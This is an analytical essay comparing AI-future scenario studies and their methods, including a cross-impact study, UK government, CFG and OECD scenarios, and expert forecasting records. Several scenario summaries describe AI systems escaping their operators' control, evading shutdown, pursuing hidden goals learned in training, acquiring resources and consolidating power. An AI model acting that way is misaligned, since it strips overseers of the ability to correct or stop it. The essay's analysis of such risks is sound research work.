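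*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, argues that, without outside constraints, the organisations most responsible for addressing AI risks have structural reasons not to do so. In other dangerous industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to correct this problem. If companies become more powerful than governments, it is unclear who would enforce such rules.

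### Shadow Intelligent Networks

This future is based on Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggested that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, each built to perform particular tasks. This challenged the common assumption that a superintelligent system would be a single agent pursuing its own goals. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task, including AI research. AI could therefore improve very quickly without any system modifying itself.

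In a less orderly future, researchers discover that general abilities can emerge when machines communicate across networks. Agents then organise themselves on smart electricity grids and advanced communications networks, and adapt to each other. Kilian and colleagues name misaligned goals and runaway distributed systems as the risks, but don't fully explain how one leads to the other.

Each agent could plausibly pursue a slightly wrong objective and respond to the others, producing combined behaviour that nobody intended. Operators then couldn't solve the problem by switching off one machine. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes a similar "ecosystem" scenario, in which many autonomous agents depend on each other and are almost impossible to stop. Shutting down agents that run the electricity grid, for example, could mean shutting down the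 grid.

The study has some evidence that interacting systems can behave in unexpected ways. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, competing agents developed strategies nobody had taught them, and automated trading has contributed to sudden market crashes. But neither example shows that many modest systems can become generally intelligent by communicating. The crashes also show that simple trading programs can together cause serious damage without becoming generally intelligent.

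Drexler was more optimistic about preventing AI systems from working together against people. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his report, he summarises the conditions for this. The systems should have different knowledge and roles, some should compete to propose solutions while others look for flaws, and the critics should not remember earlier interactions. He adds that models don't have to communicate with each other or have persistent memory. The networks in the Kilian study depend on communication and adaptation, so they lack some of his main safeguards.

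Even so, Drexler warned that AI services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he called for research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. In the later review, he expects competition between services to produce tendencies such as acquiring resources, even if no individual service has that goal. This expectation is a better argument for runaway networks than the Kilian study provides.

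The low impact rating for this future may reflect a change in definition. The survey's accompanying document, *Definitions for Conditions*, describes a "high narrow" state, in which systems match or exceed humans at most tasks but each works only in its own domain. The paper replaces it with "AI ecology", in which systems adapt and evolve together. Respondents gave this state an impact score of 0.32, lower than the 0.41 for AI that barely improves. If many respondents were rating separate, specialised services, their score is poor evidence about self-organising networks.

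The study also calls this a "low-capability" future, although it defines an AI ecology as reaching human or superhuman ability in several domains. Its description of diffusion is also unclear. If a few companies own the networks, they could cooperate to shut them down, but a shutdown would be much harder if anyone could run the agents.

### Emergence

In one scenario, governments declare AI a strategic national asset and race to dominate it. Some companies work with the military, governments nationalise others, and research becomes secret and very expensive. Existing methods keep improving until a compute overhang produces a sudden jump in ability. A fast takeoff to superintelligence follows, controlled by a single company or government programme in East or South Asia.

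The developers now have an extremely capable system whose goals they haven't been able to verify. It may have learned a goal that led to good behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour in the real world. Resources would help it achieve almost any goal, so it acquires them, and people lose control.

Kilian and colleagues argue most carefully for the last part of this chain. Developers might judge a system trustworthy until a small change in its circumstances reveals that it has the wrong goal. If an autonomous weapon passes its tests but fails on the battlefield, they discover the problem too late. On power-seeking, Kilian and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued in 2008 that AI systems would develop certain drives unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. They also cite the hide-and-seek agents, which hoarded objects, but this shows only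 that a simple system can learn to gather resources when doing so helps it win.

They give much less support for the sudden jump, and the survey's instructions were to assume that AI could repeatedly improve itself. They also don't explain how the arms race would lead to the loss of control. Secrecy lets fewer outsiders check a system, and the fear of losing gives developers a reason to use it before they understand it. Without that link, the same accident could happen in a laboratory with no rivals.

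### Could each risk appear in the other futures?

Respondents gave misuse an impact score of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for failures and 0.58 for structural risks, so the main class of risk in the mildest future is the one with the highest impact score. This can happen because respondents rated each state separately, whereas the damage from misuse depends on what the attacker can do. Koessler and Schuett mention terrorists who use AI to obtain or create pathogens, which would be far worse than most cyber-attacks possible with the AI of 2022.

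Misuse could happen in any of the four futures. In Emergence, for instance, the government that controls the most powerful system might use it to dominate its neighbours, even if the system follows its instructions exactly. The study can't easily represent a future with several serious risks, because it defines misuse as the main risk only when alignment is "under control".

Failures could also happen wherever people rely on AI, and structural harm doesn't require companies to replace states. An arms race could cause a war before anyone builds AGI, and mistrust between isolated countries could do the same in Balancing Act. Power-seeking by AI depends more on which future occurs, because it requires a system capable enough to acquire and keep resources. Slow progress would delay this danger, giving researchers more time to find a solution.

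Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated weapons and cyber-attacks, the centralisation of power, and competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. These correspond to the main dangers of several different futures. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% probability of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%. Their answers don't test the Kilian scenarios directly, but they suggest that planners shouldn't assume a risk disappears because conditions improve.

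### Missing combinations

None of the four futures has international cooperation as its outcome for race dynamics. Respondents gave cooperation a likelihood of 0.37, which is low but still higher than the 0.33 for a slow takeoff, which does appear in the futures. They also gave cooperation one of the lowest impact scores, 0.13. The study therefore describes four ways AI could cause harm, but not how countries might reach a much safer outcome or what could still go wrong there.

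A scenario with fast progress and strong cooperation would be a particularly useful addition. Such a future would be very unusual and have its own problems, but the study's averaging rule makes it look unremarkable by giving it an impact of 0.51, about the same as a moderate competitive takeoff alone.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a fast takeoff as one in which AI abilities grow faster than outsiders can observe. International inspectors might therefore discover a dangerous system too late, so countries would need effective controls before the takeoff began. Cooperation would reduce the pressure to use an untested system, but it wouldn't reveal that system's goals. Comparing this future with Emergence would help show how much of the danger comes from the arms race and how much from the technology.

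A Western-led version of Emergence is also missing. The chain from a compute overhang to inner misalignment doesn't depend on where the developer is based, and respondents rated the US or Western Europe a more likely origin for advanced AI (0.78) than the Asia-Pacific region (0.54). Changing the region in Emergence to the US or Western Europe raises its average likelihood score from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowers its average impact score from 0.78 to 0.70. The impact score falls because respondents trusted Western developers more, which is not evidence that those developers' systems would be better aligned. A government reading the study could wrongly conclude that the worst risk comes only from foreign laboratories.

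Fast progress might also involve several leading developers. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, a single superintelligence could technically take a decisive lead, but politics or competition between AI systems prevents it. Several developers could then have very powerful systems, and each would have little time to decide whether to trust the others. The Kilian study includes a fast takeoff only when one organisation controls the result.

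Takahashi also considers the possibility that AI never reaches human level. The Kilian survey's starting assumption ruled this out, so even in the Balancing Act scenario, advanced AI still arrives, but later.

### The study's view of the risks

Kilian and colleagues are most concerned about systems that pursue goals in unexpected ways, and their discussion of the risks concentrates on misalignment, power-seeking and unpredictable failures. They discuss structural risks more briefly, comparing them to climate change and migration because such risks could gradually make the world less stable. They write that inner alignment seems "hopeless", although respondents gave it the lowest impact score of the three technical risks, 0.56. They don't examine misuse, the main danger in Balancing Act, in the discussion, but they include malicious use among the serious risks in the conclusion.

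They argue that even a small chance of an extreme outcome should lead governments to question their assumptions. This is a good reason to investigate such outcomes, but it doesn't show how much to spend on preventing each one. To decide that, a government would need some idea of how likely the outcomes are and how much each precaution would help. The four futures don't provide this information.

Their main recommendation for national security is that defence research look beyond autonomous weapons. They think it has focused too narrowly on whether AI weapons can be trusted, will be misused or will cause accidents. They think it should also study what happens when AI systems pursue goals of their own, particularly before governments connect them to critical infrastructure. This follows from the concern about inner misalignment, since a system that behaves well in tests could still be dangerous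 once it controls a power grid.

The study also recommends monitoring how the factors change and affect one another. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian had tentatively listed 129 measurable indicators for this purpose. Monitoring could, for example, help governments notice research becoming more centralised. It would be less useful against a takeoff that lasted only hours, or a misaligned goal that stayed hidden until the system was in use.

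Kilian and colleagues conclude that governance and regulation are unlikely to solve the technical problems. This is convincing for inner misalignment, because engineers can't learn from a law how to find a hidden goal. But governance could give them more time to look for one, or stop a company from using a system before they had finished. The conclusion also applies less well to Balancing Act and Accelerating Change, because better alignment techniques wouldn't prevent cyber-attacks in the first or limit corporate power in the second, and both problems need political solutions.

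## What futures do other scenario methods produce for AI?

English-language searches for cross-impact studies that use ScenarioWizard (a program for CIB) or MICMAC (a French technique that traces indirect influences through a matrix) found none on global AI development besides Kilian's.

The most similar studies are narrower in scope or give few details of how their factors interact. *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* draws on a survey of professors, managers and AI experts, and covers only Iran, up to 2035. Its four scenarios are AI Vacuum, AI Renaissance, AI Mirage and AI Transactions. SBS's *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025) combines a probabilistic model with a Delphi process, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. It covers both AI and geopolitics, and assigns a high probability to AI-induced unemployment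 of 40–50%.

*AI Futures*, a self-published study with no named author, reports 1.3 billion simulated runs across 64 scenarios. The most likely scenario has a probability of only 11.6%, which the study presents as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But dividing the future into 64 scenarios tends to produce low probabilities, since the average is 1.6%. The large number of runs removes random error from the simulation, but it doesn't correct errors in the starting probabilities.

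Most AI scenarios come from methods in which experts don't judge influences one by one. These methods still have to account for how factors interact, and they do so in very different ways.

### Two axes

In the simplest method, analysts choose two uncertainties, give each one two extremes, and describe the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the advance of AI with the development of talent to get four futures for jobs in 2030. In one, Supercharged Progress, AI makes exponential breakthroughs and workers are widely ready to use it.

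*The future of AI in the world of work* (2024), from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, also looks at work, this time in 2035. Its grid crosses geopolitical tensions with social acceptance of AI. The EESC's and the Forum's grids cover nearly the same subject but share no axis, and the choice of axes largely determines what the four futures can be about. The EESC's grid has no separate place for a world where AI stops improving, and the Forum's has none for a world where the public rejects AI.

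A grid also treats its axes as independent, because it gives every combination equal standing. The EESC's first scenario doesn't fit this assumption. It combines low tensions with high acceptance, and tensions are low partly because the fast rollout of AI, along with problems such as climate change, convinced countries to cooperate. The grid, unlike a cross-impact matrix, has no way to record this effect of AI on geopolitics.

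*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) argues that analysts should pair scenarios of how AI develops with scenarios of the world it arrives in. It cites the history of atomic technology, whose effects depended heavily on when and where it emerged. The Forum's grid is a very small version of this idea, with one axis for the technology and one for the people it affects.

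### Six critical uncertainties

The UK government's scenarios use more factors. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents a first set, which dates from 2023 but was not published until April 2025. More than 70 experts took part. The team chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. It compared every outcome with every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

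Voting for diversity in that last step favours futures that contrast with one another, whether or not they would last, whereas CIB keeps the combinations that sustain themselves.

The update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
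|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open models are about as good as closed ones. The scale covers only the range the team considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

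In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 and most organisations keep AI under close supervision. Hostile states still use it to sway voters, and many young people come to depend on AI companions. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but the free models nearly match the commercial ones. Businesses and criminals both gain cheap tools, and the criminals' attacks generally outpace the defences. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

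In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, allies agree on safety standards, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all of the market, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend this kind of pairing, which places the same technology in two different societies.

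In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The US controls the best systems, and China is close behind. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training, but because of the race, people dismiss the warning signs and give it control of critical systems. Take-Off isn't paired with a scenario in which governments cooperate, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger would remain if they did.

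### How the six uncertainties affect each other

The Government Office for Science defines its axes as uncertainties that should be independent of each other, but its annex lists ways they influence one another. For example, capable, secure and widely adopted AI makes high labour displacement more likely. People give secure systems more freedom to act, so fewer workers have to supervise them.

These lists form a rough cross-impact matrix that shows the direction of each influence but not its strength, and readers can use them to test the scenarios. Augmented Growth scores higher than Open Frontier on capability (3 against 1), security (5 against 2) and adoption (4 against 3). All three should increase displacement, but Augmented Growth has less of it (2 against 3). These three influences alone can't produce that result, whatever weight an analyst gives each one.

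In the story, the cause is that laws, social attitudes and practical limits keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while companies in Open Frontier more often replace staff with AI. This difference is plausible, but it is part of the displacement factor and has no score of its own. A CIB study would probably make it a seventh factor and ask experts what would cause such laws and attitudes to hold. Their answer may be the most useful thing for a government to know about the scenario.

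Some of the listed influences could have opposite effects. Very capable AI could start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating, and so could low security. Augmented Growth depends on the second effect, because its safety standards follow dangerous incidents. CIB would require experts to decide which effect is stronger, or to add a factor that determines which one applies.

Some of the scores are hard to follow. The cooperation scores for Transformation Economy and Open Frontier look reversed under the office's own definition, in which a 1 means rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains. Transformation Economy gets a 1, although its description is mostly about countries that depend on American technology and have little bargaining power. Open Frontier gets a 2, although it has constant cyber-attacks between states and a conflict in East Asia that cuts the supply of chips.

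Six uncertainties with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, and the 2026 report describes no new search through them. Four of its scenarios are revisions of earlier ones, and the team added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities. A full CIB matrix would need 750 scores, fewer than half the number in the Polycrisis Core Model, so a project with this much expert help could have built one.

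### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. These variables give only four combinations, so at least two scenarios share one. The variables are mainly a guide for readers, and CFG used a larger model to build the scenarios.

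That model has nine yes-or-no factors:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers know how to align AI that is too capable for people to check.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- A very large model is freely available.
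- The US and China have both launched huge state projects to win the race.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits.

These make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, as in a morphological analysis. It describes four such rules, which together leave 210 combinations. The team used its judgement to group these into about ten main stories, which it later revised. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but outside experts argued that rivals might settle into a long standoff, so Arms Race now has an ending for each outcome.

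The exclusions deserve more attention than the final stories because they remove some futures from the reader's view. One rule excludes any state-led race in which AI can't yet speed up its own research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't treat such AI as a national security priority. But governments can race because they expect AI to gain that ability. CFG's own Plateau scenario mentions that talk of an AI arms race dominated early 2025, well before anyone had automated AI research.

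Another rule excludes futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. This is correct if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, both conditions would hold, because the American lead would be negative and so count as less than a year. The rule therefore removes a future in which China pulls well ahead, a possibility that the Government Office for Science takes seriously, at least for the years after 2030 if progress slows.

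A third rule leaves out scenarios in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. CFG says it excluded this outcome because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely". The published rule lists the opposite case, open models with failed safeguards, apparently by mistake.

CFG also tried to choose factors that don't cause one another. It excluded ten others as earlier causes, such as a Chinese move against Taiwan, and three as later effects, such as job losses. This makes sense when listing combinations of factors, because closely linked factors would produce many combinations that could never occur. Cross-impact analysts instead keep linked factors and score the links.

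CFG's nine factors still influence one another. CFG notes that a developer far ahead would have more time to work on alignment, and that open models make it harder for anyone to get far ahead. Neither effect makes a combination of outcomes impossible, so a test that only removes combinations can't account for them. Scoring all the links between the factors would take 288 judgements.

### The five CFG scenarios

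In the Plateau scenario, progress runs into technical limits and AI becomes useful in narrow ways. In one ending, A Bright Winter, cheap models spread and people have time to adapt. In another, Decentralised Mayhem, open models cause a surge in cybercrime. In the Big AI scenario, a few companies control more capable agents. It ends either with an economy of tireless digital workers or with companies that even governments can't challenge.

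Diplomacy includes an international agreement. A major AI incident slows the growth of training, and in one ending, Licensed Utopia, progress continues under control. Arms Race leads to a standoff or to a war over Taiwan. Progress is fastest in Take-off, and in its Loss of Control ending, AI systems try to consolidate their own power. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open models, CFG revised Take-off's other ending to include many developers around the world.

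CFG gave rough numbers for these scenarios. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth later slows in every scenario. To measure the automation of AI research, CFG used RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning tasks on which the best score in 2024 was 0.75. Its estimate for the end of 2025 in Take-off, the most extreme scenario, was 1.21, the same as the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus.

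### Levels of ability

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four paths to 2030 that differ only in what AI can do. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each path, the paper estimates AI's level on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, memory and handling objects, on a scale where 5 is about human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

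The four main paths assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. Forgetful AI, for instance, is a variant of continued progress, while in Simple AI Agents, progress has stalled except in the agents' ability to check their own reasoning. Nine five-point scales allow almost two million profiles, and the paper describes twelve of them. It doesn't test which abilities depend on others, so it can't show whether, say, an AI with excellent problem solving and a poor memory could exist.

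Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the longest tasks AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If progress stalled, they put the limit at about four hours for software engineering but only three minutes for using a computer to reach a set goal. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and its software figure was soon out of date. The Government Office for Science reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured 12 hours by February 2026. Progress could still stall later, and Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau.

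One interaction examined closely is the effect of AI on its own development. Progress accelerates partly because AI helps to write the software for better AI. The evidence available at the time was mixed. In trials at three large companies, developers using coding assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same time. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they were working faster. These trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how much later systems help.

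The paper also lists regulation, public opinion, investment and geopolitical fragmentation as things that could speed up or slow down AI, but none of them varies between its scenarios. A stall in progress would therefore count as the same scenario whether AI methods stopped working, investors lost interest or governments stepped in, even though a minister would need a different response to each.

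In the terms of the Kilian study, the OECD's paths are four states of a single factor, capability, described in far more detail than in his survey. The OECD fairly presents *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* as a baseline for analysing the effects of AI. Such an analysis would also need to describe the world in which the AI is introduced.

Of all these projects, this one comes closest to a forecast. It assigns no probabilities, but the team asked the nine researchers it interviewed what they expected for 2030, and their answers matched slowing or continuing progress. All nine still considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

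### Single storylines

A storyline follows one path in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 storyline, *What 2026 looks like*, traces the growth of computing power, better algorithms and the incentives of institutions. CFG names it as an influence. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published another storyline, *AI 2027*.

A story can include effects that the other methods miss, because it can show what happens first and what follows. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year for this reason. In one of them, Decentralised Mayhem, a leading company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire its researchers, and an open version is available within months. By December 2027, a research collective has broken the open version's safeguards, and uncensored versions begin to circulate. A wave of attacks follows, governments ban the open publication of large models, and companies with closed models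 make money selling protection.

In this scenario, AI spreads widely, and the resulting harm then strengthens the large companies. On a grid with an axis for concentration, this future has to go at one end or the other. In a cross-impact matrix, it would be a chain of entries: wide diffusion promotes misuse, misuse promotes strict laws, and strict laws hinder diffusion. Running succession on such a matrix might lead to stable, concentrated control of AI, or it might produce a cycle. The story gives only one outcome, and a reader who doubts any single step can't tell what would happen without that step.

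Adding detail also makes a story less probable, even as it makes the story more convincing. If a storyline has ten steps and each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 35% chance, and few claims about the politics of AI in 2028 deserve a probability as high as 90%.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the studies that describe several futures:

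| Study | What it varies | Futures | How it treats interactions | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 factors with 46 states | 4 | correlations between respondents' ratings | misuse, loss of human judgement, runaway networks, power-seeking AI |
| World Economic Forum | AI advancement, talent | 4 | crosses the axes freely | disruption of jobs |
| EESC | geopolitical tensions, social acceptance | 4 | crosses the axes freely; some links in the stories | effects on working life |
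| Government Office for Science | 6 uncertainties | 5 | removed incoherent combinations in 2023; lists directions of influence | cyber-attacks, unemployment, dependence on foreign AI, loss of control |
| CFG | 9 yes-or-no factors | 5, with 10 endings | removes pairs and triplets; links in the stories | cybercrime, corporate power, war, loss of control |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 9 abilities | 4, with 8 variants | assumes steady relative progress | not covered for each path |

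In none of the studies in the table do experts score how strongly one state promotes another. The Government Office for Science comes closest, but its lists don't include strengths and have no visible role in selecting the scenarios.

Several types of future nevertheless keep returning:

| Type | Kilian and colleagues | Government Office for Science | CFG | Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
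| Slow or stalled progress | Balancing Act | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Plateau | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows |
| Wide diffusion with misuse | Balancing Act | Open Frontier | Decentralised Mayhem | – |
| A few dominant companies | Accelerating Change | Transformation Economy | Big AI | – |
| Arms race | Emergence | Take-Off | Arms Race | – |
| Very fast progress and loss of control | Emergence | Take-Off | Loss of Control | Progress Accelerates (ability only) |
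| International cooperation | – | Augmented Growth | Diplomacy | – |

Scenarios with similar labels can still differ, most clearly in how much progress a "stalled" future allows. In Kilian's Balancing Act, AI stays near its 2022 level for decades, and in the OECD's first path it stays close to its 2025 level. The British team renamed its old "AI Disappoints" scenario because it no longer thought AI likely to disappoint outright, so even its Slow Burn scenario has AI writing nearly all code by 2030.

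Emergence and Take-Off look almost identical. Both have a sudden jump in AI ability, an arms race and a system that has learned the wrong goal. But Kilian and colleagues put the winning developer in East or South Asia in Emergence, while the British team puts it in the US in Take-Off. The Kilian study has no Western-led version of this scenario.

The other two projects also cover cooperation, where Kilian left a gap. In both Augmented Growth and Diplomacy, serious incidents help bring it about. Neither team seems to have found an easy way for governments to cooperate before something goes wrong. This may be a sound judgement about politics or a convenient plot device, since a disaster lets a writer change a government's position with little explanation. Cross-impact judgements would help here because experts would have to say how strongly an incident promotes cooperation and whether it might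 promote blame and secrecy instead.

Scenarios with wide diffusion usually have slow progress, as in Balancing Act, Open Frontier and Plateau. This is sensible because followers can catch up when the leaders slow down. But fast progress with wide diffusion is also possible if several developers find the same methods or somebody leaks them. Of the ten CFG endings, the revised one for Take-Off comes closest to this combination. A world where almost anyone could run an extremely capable system would combine the dangers of Open Frontier and Take-Off, so it is odd that so little has been written about it.

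### Do the studies confirm each other?

The recent studies share many contributors, so planners have less reason to take these types seriously than if several teams had arrived at them separately. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, contributed to the CFG scenarios and reviewed the British ones. His co-author Dexter Docherty also contributed to CFG's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, advised CFG and the British team. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were among CFG's 20 experts.

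CFG lists *AI 2027* among the inputs to its scenarios, along with work by Convergence Analysis, whose informal network brought scenario writers together regularly to criticise each other's drafts. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. *AI 2027* projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4 times a year, and CFG's figure for its fastest scenario is 3.5. Because CFG relied on *AI 2027*'s projections, the two should count as one successful forecast if both turn out to be right about computing power.

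The British and OECD accounts of AI's abilities are closer still. The three British trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, match the upper three of the OECD's four paths. In the middle one, both reports describe AI doing tasks that would take a person a month. The British phrase "within those bounds towards a given objective" differs from the OECD's by one word. The British report lists the OECD paper among its references, so it very probably borrowed from it. There is nothing wrong with that, but it means a minister who reads both reports gets only one opinion about capabilities.

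The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also links the OECD paper to the British team's work. The report's writing team gave input to the OECD paper, and Bengio was one of the paper's nine interviewees. According to OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report, which the British team cites.

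Shared reviewers can improve a study, as they did when they persuaded CFG that an arms race need not end in war. Some of the overlap can't be copying, because Kilian and colleagues finished their study in 2022, before any of these projects began, and they already had a slow future, a future of dominant companies and a race that ends in loss of control. This is better evidence that the types come naturally to people who think about AI risk, but it isn't much evidence about the future, because those people had read many of the same books. Judging by their names, the Iranian scenarios have more to do with whether a country gets useful AI at all, a question that hardly arises for researchers in London or California.

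The way the teams chose their futures also makes the same extremes likely to recur across studies. The British experts voted for a diverse set, and CFG looked for "must-have" scenarios that differ in ways that matter to policymakers. Both methods favour clear contrasts over mixtures in between. Neither team gave its scenarios probabilities, so a type that appears in every study may still be less likely than one that appears in none. CFG, for example, dropped a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, although it didn't consider that future unlikely.

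## How far can the expert judgements be trusted?

The recent AI scenarios share so many contributors and sources that their agreement is weak evidence. Their value depends on the judgements behind them, and some kinds of judgement are much easier to check than others:

| Judgement | Example | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors matter | Does public opinion belong in the model? | Partly. Events can expose a missing factor but can't prove that a list is complete. |
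| Which states are possible | Could AI progress stall for a decade? | In one direction. If it happens, it was possible. |
| How strongly one state acts on another | Does an arms race speed up AI? | Rarely, and only by comparison with past cases. |
| How likely a state is | Will AI reach a given test score by 2027? | Yes, over many forecasts with deadlines. |
| How harmful a state is | How many people would an AI-assisted attack kill? | Only if similar harm has already happened. |

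The third kind of judgement fills the cross-impact matrix and is among the hardest to check. If an arms race and rapid progress both happen, nobody can rerun the decade without the race to see how much the race affected progress. Almost all the evidence on accuracy concerns the fourth kind.

### The record on AI forecasts

Experts' early predictions about AI have a poor record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known claims, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that their predictions of when AI would arrive were unreliable. Koessler and Schuett cite this work when they warn AI developers not to take expert forecasts at face value, especially forecasts of unprecedented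 events.

Better evidence comes from questions with a deadline and a clear answer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6% (FRI, 2025), but AI systems did it in 2025.

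Forecasters often measure such misses with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. The experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise proves little, because events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. It would take many questions to show that the forecasters consistently expect too little.

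The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since begun to collect them through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in November 2025, in which 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a 2026 account of the panel's fourth survey, concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

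The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Changing their forecasts was a sensible response to the evidence, but such changes create a problem for cross-impact studies, which can take months. A matrix might combine scores from before and after a shift, and so represent a mixture of views that nobody would hold.

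Experts do not necessarily underestimate everything about AI, so it would be wrong to adjust all their forecasts upward. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The specialists may be right about those outcomes too, but nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction. Experts could therefore underestimate what AI will be able to do next year while overestimating the harm it will do to the world, or they could underestimate both.

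Even a forecast with a deadline can be hard to interpret. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel, in December 2030, would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then reported the answers as probabilities. A reader commenting on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted vote share differs from a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress and 70% moderate progress should answer "30%" for slow progress, while believing that it has no chance of winning the vote. The same reader also objected that FRI had not said the probabilities concerned which scenario would match reality best, and FRI agreed to correct this second fault.

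### Why good forecasters may misjudge interactions

Experts who score the effect of rivalry on AI progress have no trend to extend and may never find out whether they were right, whereas people forecasting a benchmark score can extend a trend and soon check the result. The two tasks also require different knowledge. A machine-learning researcher may know exactly why programming scores are rising but have no special insight into how a government reacts when it falls behind.

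The benchmark results don't show that the matrices are wrong, because an expert could underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that an arms race speeds up AI. Some errors in strength also don't affect the results of CIB, since halving every score that a factor receives leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. But an error that favours one state over another, such as overrating every reason why rivalry might lead to secrecy, can change them.

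Conditional forecasts resemble cross-impact judgements more closely. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, run with FRI. They predicted how much hypothetical developments would speed up AI progress and how this would affect society. METR wanted to know what its test results would imply and where the experts disagreed most.

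Conditional forecasts can only be partly checked. If an expert makes ten and each condition has a 20% chance of being met, only about two will be scored. A cross-impact judgement also compares two situations, one with an arms race and one without, and only one of them will happen. Even a perfect record on the scored forecasts wouldn't show that the experts had the causes right, because a common cause can produce the same conditional probabilities.

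### How panels go wrong

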